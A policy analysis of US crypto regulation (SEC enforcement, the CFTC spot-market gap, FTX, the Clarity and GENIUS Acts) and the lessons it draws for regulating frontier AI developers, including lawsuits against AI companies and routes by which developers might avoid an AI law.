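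After two and a half years, Coinbase had won the right to a better explanation from the SEC. Judge Stephanos Bibas joined the ruling but wrote separately that the SEC's approach might violate the constitutional guarantee of fair notice. He compared the suits against Coinbase and Binance, which the SEC had filed a day apart. Of the tokens listed on both exchanges, the SEC named six as securities only in the Coinbase suit and three only in the Binance suit. The SEC had said both lists were incomplete, but Bibas found the mismatch hard to explain.

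### Gensler's argument that the law was clear

Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 to January 2025, thought the companies understood the law well enough and chose not to comply. "There's actually a lot of clarity," he said in August 2021. Neither the 1933 definition of a security nor *Howey* exempted assets recorded on a blockchain. In his view, the public needs honest disclosure whenever a team raises money from it by promising to build something valuable, regardless of the technology, and a company that wanted different rules was asking for an exemption that other financial firms did not have. His enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said in April 2024 that crypto firms had spent a decade making that request in various disguises and that court after court had turned them down.

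Gensler also denied that he had started a campaign. The SEC had already brought, by his count, about 80 actions under Clayton, and since 2018 crypto had generally made up only five to seven percent of the agency's enforcement work.

Much of the evidence supports him. Ambro agreed that the SEC's official position had been public since the DAO Report, and that remarks by a chairman or other official, such as Hinman's 2018 speech, did not change it. Coinbase itself warned investors that such remarks were not binding, in a filing it made before selling shares to the public in 2021. Ambro also saw nothing strange about a new financial product fitting badly into old rules, since laws often restrict things that people would like to do.

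The court rulings support him on one kind of transaction, a company's sale of tokens directly to investors to pay for its project. Judges in the leading cases usually ruled that these sales involved a security. Even Torres ruled that way on Ripple's institutional sales. A company planning such a sale after 2017 had good reason to expect the same ruling.

The law was much less clear about trading on exchanges. Torres and Jackson rejected SEC claims about some exchange transactions, while Rakoff and Failla accepted the agency's basic theory. If four experienced federal judges with extensive briefs could not agree, a company's lawyers could hardly have been certain. Gensler himself had told Congress in May 2021 that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either the SEC or the CFTC, and that only Congress could really fix this.

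It was also unclear how a willing company could comply. Bibas described brokers who accepted Gensler's invitation to "come in and register" and then learned that they could deal only in Bitcoin and ether. At the Third Circuit hearing, the SEC's lawyer would not say whether Bitcoin was a security, although Gensler had called it a "non-security commodity" earlier that year. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who often dissented from Gensler's cases, thought this approach punished the bold while "the timid never even tried".

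### What the lawsuits achieved

Litigation did establish that a company cannot avoid the securities laws by calling its shares tokens, and it got money back for some investors. Because the SEC sued Telegram before the company had delivered its tokens, it stopped the sale in time to recover most of what buyers had paid. Many cases were also fairly quick. Cornerstone Research found that the 84 crypto lawsuits resolved by the end of 2024 had taken a median of 323 days.

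The large recoveries overstate what the SEC was likely to collect. Terraform agreed in June 2024 to pay about $4.55 billion, after a jury found it and Kwon liable for fraud. But it had filed for bankruptcy that January, so the SEC could expect to collect far less.

The suits that mattered most for exchanges ended without settling the investment-contract question. In early January 2025, Failla gave Coinbase permission to appeal immediately on that question, as Blockworks reported in *‘Arbitrary and capricious’ strikes again*. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind every federal trial judge in New York, could then have resolved the split. President Trump took office two weeks later and appointed new leaders to the SEC, and on February 27 the agency dropped the case. It dropped its suits against the exchange Kraken, the trading firm Cumberland and the software company Consensys in March, and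 the one against Binance in May. Ladan Stewart, who once led the SEC's crypto litigation team, describes the reversal in *The SEC's Revolutionized Approach to Crypto* (2026). Most of the abandoned cases concerned registration and did not allege fraud.

The SEC said that dropping the cases would help it reform its approach to crypto, and that the decision did not rest "on any assessment of the merits", according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*. It never conceded that its legal theory was wrong, so a future chair could use the theory again against other companies. The agency's staff have since published readings of the law that are friendlier to crypto, and the SEC moved toward formal rules in 2026. But companies that registered or left the market because of the lawsuits had followed a policy that lasted less than four years.

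An agency can reverse a rule only through a new rulemaking that a court can review, but the SEC needed no such process to drop its suits. This is probably the most serious drawback of making law through lawsuits, because even an argument that wins in court is an unreliable guide to future policy.

### Suing AI companies under general law

Government lawyers have begun suing AI companies too, mostly under consumer protection laws that do not mention AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14 (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific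 protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In September 2024 it announced a settlement in which DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. That month the FTC also acted against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The SEC had already reversed its approach to crypto in a similar way, on a larger scale.

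Suits like these can be useful because a court can order a company to stop making a false claim, and sometimes to compensate people or change a product. Investigators can obtain internal documents that the company would not have published. Officials also do not have to wait for Congress or define "frontier model", because the law against false claims already covers models of any size.

But the laws cover only certain kinds of wrong. To prove deception, the government must show a misleading statement or omission. If a developer promises to test each model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC could sue over the broken promise, but a developer can reduce that risk by promising less. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This test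 is much better suited to a chatbot that harms its users than to a model that a company uses only internally, or one that criminals steal and use against strangers. Neither kind of claim gives an agency the power to inspect every new model before release. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offense, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use one of its main powers to recover consumers' money.

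Suing after the harm works best when money can repair it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if it expects to be caught and can pay for the damage. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion trains a model that contributes to $3 trillion of damage. It can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Investigators may also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker, and no payment compensates the dead. Shavell did see an advantage in liability where companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, as AI developers often will. That is a reason to keep lawsuits available for ordinary injuries, but it does not help when a loss is too large to pay.

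Lawsuits can also prevent harm if the law imposes a duty that applies before the harm occurs. Because Telegram had to register its sale, the SEC could stop the company without waiting for anyone to lose money. Some states now impose advance duties on frontier developers, but the general consumer laws impose no comparable duty for a dangerous model.

Courts rarely fill such a gap by ordering an agency to act. In the Coinbase ruling, Ambro contrasted the company's mainly economic complaint with a 2002 case about hexavalent chromium. The federal workplace safety agency had begun work on a rule in 1993 and still had not issued one almost ten years later, though it estimated that exposure over a working lifetime would cause 88 to 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers. The Third Circuit ordered the agency to proceed with the rule. Someone who petitioned for a rule to prevent deadly AI accidents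 would have a better argument than Coinbase had, but would still lose unless Congress had given an agency the power to write that rule.

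## Unsupervised markets and moves offshore

While the SEC and the CFTC argued over other tokens, bitcoin, the largest one, traded without a federal market supervisor. If an exchange sold only bitcoin for immediate delivery, neither agency could require it to get a license, open its books or keep customers' money separate from its own.

### The spot-market gap

*Why Congress Needs to Act* (Behnam, 2022) described how this limited the CFTC, which Behnam chaired. His staff could not watch trading on a spot exchange, so a case had to begin with a tip or referral. The agency had still brought more than 60 crypto cases since 2014, with penalties of just over $820 million. He thought these cases covered only a fraction of the fraud, and by the time his lawyers could act, customers had often lost their money.

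Spot exchanges generally needed Treasury registration and state licenses, but these did little to fill the gap because they mostly deal with money laundering and payments. In the Senate Agriculture Committee's hearing transcript, *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2024), Senator Tina Smith asked whether crypto exchanges had to keep customers' money separate or get them the best available price. Behnam answered no each time, adding that the SEC could impose such duties where the tokens were securities. A customer's protection therefore depended on whether a token was a security, a question nobody had settled.

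The gap was still open in late 2026. Before the Senate vote on the Clarity Act in September, Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, complained to NPR that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight. On October 5 the CFTC proposed an opt-in system for supervising exchanges that let retail customers trade with borrowed money. The agency already has some authority over such trades, but only Congress can give it authority over the whole spot market, as Lang and Shakil (2026) noted in *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules*. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026), the plan would cover some purchases that customers pay for in full, if the exchange had offered them credit. It would still exclude genuine spot sales in some circumstances.

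### What happened at FTX

FTX shows how the gap affected customers, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, controlled several exchanges under different regulators. John J. Ray III, who became chief executive the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, described most of them to the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022).

| Business | Customers | Oversight | After the collapse |
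|---|---|---|---|
| FTX.com, based in the Bahamas | People outside the US | Licenses in some foreign markets | Bankrupt, with customer money missing |
| FTX US | Americans, about a million by Bankman-Fried's count | Treasury registration and state money-transmission licenses | Bankrupt |
| LedgerX | US and foreign traders of derivatives | CFTC | Solvent and open |
| FTX Japan | People in Japan | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Bankrupt, but repaid customers from February 2023 |

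Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a crypto hedge fund. Alameda could borrow FTX.com customers' money with no effective limit, and used it for trades that exposed the customers to huge losses. *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022), prepared for a House committee, adds that the group had spent about $5 billion on businesses and investments, many of them perhaps worth a fraction of the price, and had paid or lent more than $1 billion to insiders. When doubts about Alameda spread in early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw and FTX could not pay them. Senator Amy Klobuchar put the shortfall in its balance sheet at $8 billion. Ray, who had worked on the Enron bankruptcy, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

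LedgerX had to follow CFTC rules. It kept customers' property separate, held capital to cover up to a year of operating costs, and had an independent accountant audit its digital assets every year. The rules also separated it from the rest of FTX, so Alameda could not take LedgerX customers' money.

The same separation left the CFTC with no legal authority to examine any FTX company except LedgerX, even while the agency was considering FTX's December 2021 request to change LedgerX's license. Behnam and his staff met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months about that request.

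FTX Japan is a second example of supervision working. Japanese law required it to keep customers' assets separate from its own, and a local regulator had ordered it to hold its assets in Japan, according to the FSA's *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2022). FTX Japan went into bankruptcy with the rest of the group but was the first FTX business to return customers' money, Bloomberg reported in *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* (2023). Ray said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022) that many of the group's regulated or licensed subsidiaries were solvent.

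Supervision may not explain all of this. FTX bought LedgerX as a going concern, for $300 million according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Examiner Clears Sullivan & Cromwell in Robinhood Shares Deal* (2024), so LedgerX probably had better systems and managers than the businesses Bankman-Fried built. A license alone also offered little protection. FTX US had plenty, yet Ray put it into bankruptcy because FTX had not run it independently of FTX.com and its records were poor. The protection more likely came from a specific rule about customers' assets and a regulator that checked whether the company obeyed it.

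### How much a clear allocation would have prevented

If Congress had put the CFTC in charge of spot exchanges in 2020, under the rules the agency applied to LedgerX, FTX US would have had to register or close. Its customers would probably have been much safer.

Most of the losses were at FTX.com, which did not accept Americans. Behnam told the senators that, according to FTX's new chief executive, about 2 percent of customers' exposure came from the United States, and even that was "not supposed to happen". A law covering exchanges that serve Americans would have done little for the other 98 percent. Behnam believed the CFTC could have stopped the misconduct if FTX.com had been a registered US exchange, and that a clear framework would have drawn some foreign exchanges in. But someone misusing customers' money has a strong reason not to register where inspectors would look for the misuse.

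The conduct was also already illegal, regardless of any dispute between the SEC and the CFTC. ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* recounts that a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023 for diverting billions of dollars of customers' money. Still, supervision can catch a fraud that criminal law only punishes afterward. An inspector can find missing money by comparing what an exchange owes its customers with what its custodians hold, without first suspecting anyone of lying.

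A clear allocation of authority would therefore probably have protected most FTX US customers but few FTX.com customers, and only if the responsible agency had acted. The SEC already claimed authority over exchanges that listed securities, yet it brought no case against FTX until after the collapse.

### Whether unclear law drove firms abroad

Many people in industry and government say that FTX was offshore because US law was unclear. Senator John Boozman told the same hearing that regulation by enforcement "drives entities offshore". SEC chairman Paul Atkins made a similar claim in March 2026, blaming "regulatory turf wars", as quoted in Riely, Boyle and Sadeghi's *How SEC And CFTC Are Attempting To End Their 'Turf War'* (2026). Bankman-Fried said that agreement on which agency licensed exchanges would solve "like, 60% of the problem", according to Blockworks' *CFTC, SEC Cooperation Key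 to Solving Crypto's Regulatory Woes, FTX CEO says*, but neither he nor the other two offered a measurement to support their claims.

The most quoted measurement comes from Electric Capital, a crypto venture capital firm that counts the programmers who publish crypto code. Fortune (2024) reported that the US share of these programmers fell from 40 percent in 2018 to about 26 percent, and attributed much but not all of the decline to regulatory uncertainty. BeInCrypto reported a later count of 18.8 percent, still the largest share of any country.

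These figures are weak evidence that companies left. Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* explains that the locations are self-reported and available for about 110,000 of 366,000 programmers. The figures also differ between editions. The 26 percent for the United States alone is higher than the almost 25 percent that Squiffs's *Developers Are Leaving the United States and Europe for Asia* gives for all of North America in 2023. A country's share can also fall while its number of programmers grows. If thousands of people in India start writing crypto code, the US share drops even if nobody moves.

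The timing doesn't fit the theory well either. In Squiffs' figures, North America's share fell from 45 percent in 2015 to about 27 percent in 2022, about two and a half points a year. It then fell about two points a year until 2024, although the SEC filed its largest exchange cases in that period. Electric Capital's *The US Continues to Lose Its Share of Crypto Developers* found that other established regions, including northern and western Europe and eastern Asia, had also lost share since 2018. The US decline was the largest, so American law may explain part of it, but the spread of programming to poorer countries probably explains more.

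Trading volume is no better a guide. Foreign exchanges have long reported more trading than American ones, but much of that trading was fake. *Crypto Wash Trading*, by Lin William Cong and colleagues, estimates that fake trades made up more than 70 percent of reported volume on the unregulated exchanges it covers. Several of the biggest exchanges were also never based in the United States, so they did not leave it. Binance started in China, and FTX had its headquarters in Hong Kong before the Bahamas.

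Licensing records suggest that some companies avoid clear rules too. New York has had a crypto-specific license since 2015, and Blockworks reported that FTX US stayed out of the state because of that license and slow approvals. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority reported that more than 87 percent of crypto registration applications in the year to March 2024 were withdrawn, rejected or refused. In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking US laws on money laundering and money transmission that the Treasury had explained to crypto exchanges ten years earlier. Tax may also matter, since the Bahamas had no income tax.

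Coinbase better supports the claim that unclear law drove companies offshore. In May 2023, while still waiting for rules it had requested from the SEC, it opened an exchange licensed in Bermuda that offered foreign customers a kind of futures contract it could not readily sell at home. But it kept its main business in the United States. FTX likewise created FTX US because American rules blocked its main service. US law clearly influenced where companies sold particular products, but the evidence does not show that it caused companies to leave in general, or that they would have stayed if the rules had been clear but strict.

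### Four routes around a frontier AI law

An AI developer could try regulatory arbitrage, which means moving to a place with lighter rules or changing its structure or product to escape stricter ones.

A law that covered only models "trained in the United States" would miss an American company that trained its models on rented computers in Norway. Congress could instead cover any developer that has its main offices in the United States or offers a model to people there, wherever the training happens. Companies do move training because of law. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips that US export controls kept out of China. OpenAI announced projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, but no public evidence shows that it chose them to escape safety rules.

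A developer could also release a model's weights from abroad. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Americans could download them immediately. Congress could regulate anyone who makes a model available in the United States, but it is hard to enforce a judgment against a company with no staff or property there. Congress could get further by putting duties on the American companies that host the model or sell access to it. In 2024 it took that approach to TikTok, barring app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Such a law would not remove copies people had already downloaded. DeepSeek was already based in China, so its release does not show that American developers would move abroad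 to publish weights.

A developer could avoid a law without leaving the country by moving work to an affiliate, meaning a company under the same control. If the law applied only above a revenue line, for example, a large developer could train its models in a subsidiary that had no sales. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, prevents this by counting a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates". At FTX, Behnam's staff could inspect LedgerX but not the affiliates where the money was disappearing. This suggests that an AI statute should also let the agency examine affiliates' records and hold the controlling company responsible for its affiliates.

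Contracts can sometimes achieve the same result without common control. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its models, but did not buy the company. Britain's competition authority decided that the arrangement still counted as a merger, then cleared it. Nobody has shown that a developer used such a deal to avoid a safety law, but a definition that depends only on share ownership would give developers a reason to try.

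Finally, a developer could keep a powerful model for its own use. If legal duties began only when a company sold or released a model, they would never apply to one used only by its own staff to write software or design the next model. Congress could avoid this by making the duties begin during training or at first use, including internal use. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to a state office.

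The evidence for internal use is much better than the evidence for the other routes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model that strong in mathematics for months. Developers have ordinary reasons to wait, including safety testing, so these delays do not prove evasion. But a model kept inside the company poses the same risks whatever the reason for keeping it there.

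### What keeps AI developers in place

A frontier developer would find it much harder to leave than FTX did. A crypto exchange can run on rented servers with a few hundred employees. Training a frontier model needs huge numbers of specialized chips, and buildings and electricity that can take years to arrange. American companies design most of the leading chips, and the US government requires licenses to export them to many countries. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, the research group Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the computing power in its sample was in the United States. Cheap energy and government money abroad could reduce that share, but a company that trains in a foreign data center usually keeps its US headquarters, and so remains subject to US law.

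Staff and customers are harder to move than computers. Many of the leading researchers live around San Francisco, and a developer that relocated could lose them to a competitor that stayed. FTX.com grew into one of the world's largest exchanges without accepting American customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on American businesses, investors and cloud companies. If a law covers everyone who sells a frontier model in the United States, a developer can't avoid it by moving its head office unless it also gives up its American customers. But if the law covers only released models, a developer can stay in California and avoid it by using a model only internally.

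## Why Congress did not settle the SEC–CFTC boundary

Only Congress can put the whole spot market under a federal supervisor, and its members have been writing bills to do that since 2022. The House has passed two of them with votes from both parties, but neither has become law. The need to divide power between the SEC and the CFTC made the bills long and slowed their progress. But by the time the Clarity Act reached the Senate floor in September 2026, senators were arguing mostly about other things.

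### Two committees for two agencies

A bill in Congress normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee the SEC. The Agriculture Committee in each chamber oversees the CFTC, because American futures trading began with grain. Most derivatives trading now concerns things like interest rates and stock indexes, but the Agriculture Committees have kept oversight of the agency.

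Members of Congress have good reason to want the agency their committee oversees to do more. They question its leaders and write the changes to its statutes, so the companies it regulates have an incentive to court them and donate to their campaigns. The Agriculture Committees oversee the CFTC, and a member who let the SEC take over crypto would give up influence over a rich new industry. Earlier attempts to simplify the division of authority met the same resistance. In March 2008 the Treasury Department proposed merging the two agencies, but Congress left them separate when it rewrote much of financial regulation two years later.

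The majority's leaders in the House got around the problem by using the Rules Committee, which they control. In June 2025 the two House committees approved separate versions of the Clarity Act on the same day, Agriculture by 47–6 and Financial Services by 32–19. The Rules Committee then sent a combined text to the floor, as House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 3633* shows.

Senate leaders have no committee like that. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its part of the bill 12–11 in January 2026, with every Democrat opposed, and the Banking Committee approved its own 15–9 on May 14. Coin Insider's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Clarity Act 15-9 in Bipartisan Vote* listed the merger of the two drafts among the unresolved issues, and negotiators were still working on it in August. The committee split therefore delayed the Senate, but the House had already shown that such a split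 need not stop a bill.

### Three ways to move a token between agencies

The bills also had to specify when the SEC's authority over a token ends. In the earlier storage network example, the company created a billion tokens and kept 300 million.

The House first passed a bill to settle the boundary in May 2024, when it approved the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21) by 279–136. Under FIT21, the CFTC would take over from the SEC once the network worked and was "decentralized". Roughly, this meant that for the past year nobody could control the network alone and the company and its associates had held less than 20 percent of the tokens. The storage company, with 30 percent, would have to reduce its share before it could certify to the SEC that the network qualified. The SEC would then have 60 days to object.

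Gensler pointed out that there were more than 16,000 crypto tokens and that his staff could review only a fraction of them. Under FIT21, a token's classification also depended on how its holder had acquired it. A token earned by helping to run the network might be a commodity, while an identical token bought from the company remained under the SEC's jurisdiction.

The House's Clarity Act avoided part of this trouble by separating the company's own sales from resales. The SEC would oversee the first sale, and the CFTC would "generally regulate" transactions in what the bill calls digital commodities, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *H.R. 3633 Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*. The CFTC would oversee most resales on exchanges from the start, which would settle the question that divided Judges Torres and Rakoff.

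The company could raise up to $75 million a year without full registration if it planned to make its network "mature" within four years. A mature network is one that no person or group controls. The company could certify to the SEC that its network was mature, and the SEC would again have 60 days to object. Certification would end most of the company's reporting duties and let insiders sell more freely.

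Lawyers would probably dispute the meaning of "control". Five cooperating investors with 15 percent each could run a network together while each stayed under a 20 percent limit. New York's attorney general argued in the KuCoin case that Vitalik Buterin still had great influence over Ethereum, but such influence may not amount to control. Senator Elizabeth Warren worried that a company like Meta could escape SEC oversight by putting its stock on a blockchain. The bill's supporters answered that it excludes ordinary stock. That is a fair answer for shares that carry votes and dividends, but less so for a new token designed to resemble a share while lacking those rights.

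The Senate Banking Committee's drafts used the term "ancillary asset", which Senators Cynthia Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced in a 2022 bill. The term covers a token whose value depends on the work of the people who launched it. The token would not itself be a security, so an exchange could trade it without registering with the SEC. Its creators would have to file disclosures with the SEC until they could certify that their work no longer mattered much.

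This fits the purpose of disclosure better than a percentage does, since buyers need to know about the managers only while they depend on them. But it also brings back the hardest part of the *Howey* test. If the storage company's founders left in March but still advised the volunteers in June, the SEC and the company could easily disagree about when the duty ended. That disagreement would matter less than it does today, because it would affect one company's paperwork, while under current law the same question can decide whether an exchange is operating illegally.

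### The vote of September 15, 2026

The House passed the Clarity Act on July 17, 2025, by 294–134 (POPVOX, *H.R. 3633 — Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*). More than 70 Democrats supported it.

The CLARITY Act was harder to pass in the Senate because most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, a step called cloture. Stablecoin Insider's *CLARITY Act Cloture* (2026) reports that the majority leader, John Thune, requested a cloture vote on August 8 after an all-night session. The Senate rejected cloture 49–50 on September 15, in roll call vote 234. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* reports that Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. Republicans held 53 seats, so Thune would have needed seven Democrats even with every Republican vote. No Democrat voted for cloture, although two had backed the bill in committee.

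Senators voted only on whether to take up the bill. Had the vote succeeded, they could have offered amendments and would then have needed 60 votes again before a final vote. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) notes that senators never voted separately on the bill's rules against market manipulation. They did not vote separately on the SEC–CFTC boundary either, so the roll call cannot show which provision led senators to oppose the bill.

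Stablecoin Insider reported that negotiators still disagreed in August about rewards for holding stablecoins, ethics rules for officials, and measures against illicit finance.

The dispute over stablecoin rewards set banks against crypto companies. The GENIUS Act bars a stablecoin's issuer from paying interest, but it left room for exchanges and affiliates to reward customers for holding the coin. Banks feared that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins, leaving the banks with less money to lend. In May 2026, Senators Thom Tillis and Angela Alsobrooks proposed a compromise that would restrict payments for merely holding a coin but allow rewards for using it, and banks still objected. Coinbase had twice rejected drafts that it thought favored the banks.

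The dispute over ethics was partisan. President Trump's family had gone into the crypto business, with ventures that included a stablecoin, and many Democrats wanted to bar senior officials from profiting from an industry whose rules they were shaping. A provision strong enough for those Democrats would have applied to the president, who would have had to sign the bill.

Much of the argument over illicit finance concerned decentralized finance, which is software that lets people trade and lend tokens without a company holding their money. Banks and exchanges must verify their customers' identities. Senators disagreed about whether someone who only writes or publishes the software should have a similar duty, and about whom to hold responsible if nobody does.

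Stablecoin Insider says banks and crypto platforms fought harder over rewards than over jurisdiction. A stablecoin trade publication has some reason to see things that way, but the list of open disputes supports its view. The boundary was not entirely settled either. NPR describes the decision to give the CFTC most of the control as controversial, and critics saw it as the industry's way of avoiding strict supervision. Democrats also objected on practical grounds because the CFTC, which is supposed to have five commissioners, had only its Republican chairman when the Senate Agriculture Committee voted.

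Lummis was still arguing for the bill in November, claiming that it closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). But the bill expires with the current Congress on January 3, 2027 (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*), and its supporters would then have to start again under Democratic committee chairs.

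### Why the industry preferred the CFTC

Crypto companies had spent heavily to get a bill. Fairshake, a political group funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $130 million with its affiliates on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of that went toward defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. Members of both parties could see that opposing the industry might put their seats at risk, although the September vote suggests that the threat had limits.

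The industry preferred the CFTC even before the Clarity Act. In August 2022 the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, proposed putting the CFTC in charge of spot markets in digital commodities. Sam Bankman-Fried lobbied for their bill, and his support made it hard to defend after his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

Crypto companies had clear reasons to prefer the CFTC. In 2024 it had a budget of about $365 million, against more than $2 billion for the SEC, and it does not make the creators of a commodity publish their accounts. It also had no history of suing the main exchanges for listing unregistered securities. Industry executives deny that they were looking for a weak regulator, and some evidence supports them. In October 2021 Coinbase asked for a single new agency to oversee digital assets, so at least one large company's first aim was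 to get away from the SEC's existing rules. The CFTC's rules also worked well at LedgerX, but their success with millions of retail customers would depend on money and staff that Congress had not yet provided.

### How the GENIUS Act passed

According to the Congressional Record, the same House resolution brought the Clarity Act and the GENIUS Act to the floor in July 2025. The House passed both on the same day. The Senate had already approved the GENIUS Act, so it went to Trump, who signed it the next day.

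| | GENIUS Act | Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Stablecoins used for payment | Most other tokens and the platforms that trade them |
| Senate committees | Banking | Banking and Agriculture |
| First Senate cloture vote | 48–49, May 2025 | 49–50, September 2026 |
| Senate passage | 68–30, June 2025 | None |
| House passage | 308–122, July 2025 | 294–134, July 2025 |

The GENIUS Act was much narrower. It excludes permitted issuers' payment stablecoins from the definitions of both a security and a commodity, which removes the kind of dispute that arose over BUSD. Under the act, a bank's usual federal regulator oversees a stablecoin issued by the bank's subsidiary, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, oversees federally licensed nonbank issuers.

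An issuer with up to $10 billion of coins in circulation can choose a state supervisor instead, if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones. An issuer that grows past that limit must normally move to federal oversight or stop issuing new coins. An issuer's size is easier to check than a blockchain's "maturity" would be, because the issuer must publish a reserve report each month.

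Yet the GENIUS Act also failed its first cloture vote, by almost the same margin as the Clarity Act. GigaLaw's *In Loss for Crypto Industry, Senate Fails to Approve GENIUS Act* attributes the failure to several Democrats who voted against taking it up. Negotiators revised the text, and Thune filed for another vote on May 15, 2025 (Congressional Record, *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act*, 2025). According to press reports, the bill passed a month later with 18 Democratic votes, even though it did not stop the Trump family from profiting from stablecoins. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery recorded the final count.

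Those 18 votes are a reason to doubt that ethics alone sank the Clarity Act. The GENIUS Act was shorter and so probably easier to repair, since negotiators had fewer provisions to trade. Timing may have mattered too. The second attempt to pass the GENIUS Act came 17 months before an election, while the Clarity Act failed seven weeks before one, when Democrats had reason to hope they would soon control the Senate and could write their own bill.

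When Congress passed the narrow bill, it left the question of rewards partly open, and that question later became one of the main obstacles to the Clarity Act. Regulators also missed a July 18, 2026 deadline for the new law's detailed rules.

### Committee rivalry over AI

A frontier AI bill would face more committees than a crypto bill. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees both the Federal Trade Commission and the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the first and the Science Committee oversees the second. The House has already referred one AI bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees. A bill that covered liability would also interest the Judiciary Committees, and one about military use or spying would interest several more.

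Some senators want a new committee to bring the subject together. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a similar committee to examine AI's effects on national security, jobs, children, elections and energy (Office of Senator Gallego). In his November letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Senator Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee could "complement" the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper), but he did not say whether it could send bills to the floor.

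Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected to the idea. His committee has the most to lose from a powerful rival, and the Democrat who takes over as chair in January will have the same reason to protect it. A select committee that could only hold hearings would not threaten existing committees, but it would not solve the problem of competing bills either.

Congress has sometimes given a temporary committee real power. In June 2002 the House set up a nine-member select committee to combine its standing committees' recommendations into one bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed the bill the following month. But party leaders sat on that committee, and President Bush wanted the department. Trump's opposition to regulation makes a repeat less likely for AI.

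### A narrow AI bill or a comprehensive one

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats' new majorities will give them the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. But they will still need help to pass a law. Hickenlooper's letter says they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed for cloture. They would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

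Democrats in Congress are also divided among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that some wanted to compromise with Republicans and others wanted sweeping regulation. A bipartisan group of senators then tried to write an AI safety bill, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the effort had stalled. That week, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

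A narrow bill is more likely to pass than a broad one. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) suggests that Democrats will introduce many separate bills anyway. Cruz has warned against sweeping regulation, but Gizmodo reports that his staff have signaled he could accept "targeted" action. If a few Republicans agree with him, a bill on testing the largest developers' models might reach 60 votes. If the same bill also covered copyright, child safety, data centers and job losses, each added subject would bring in another committee and another group of opponents, as stablecoin rewards did for the Clarity Act.

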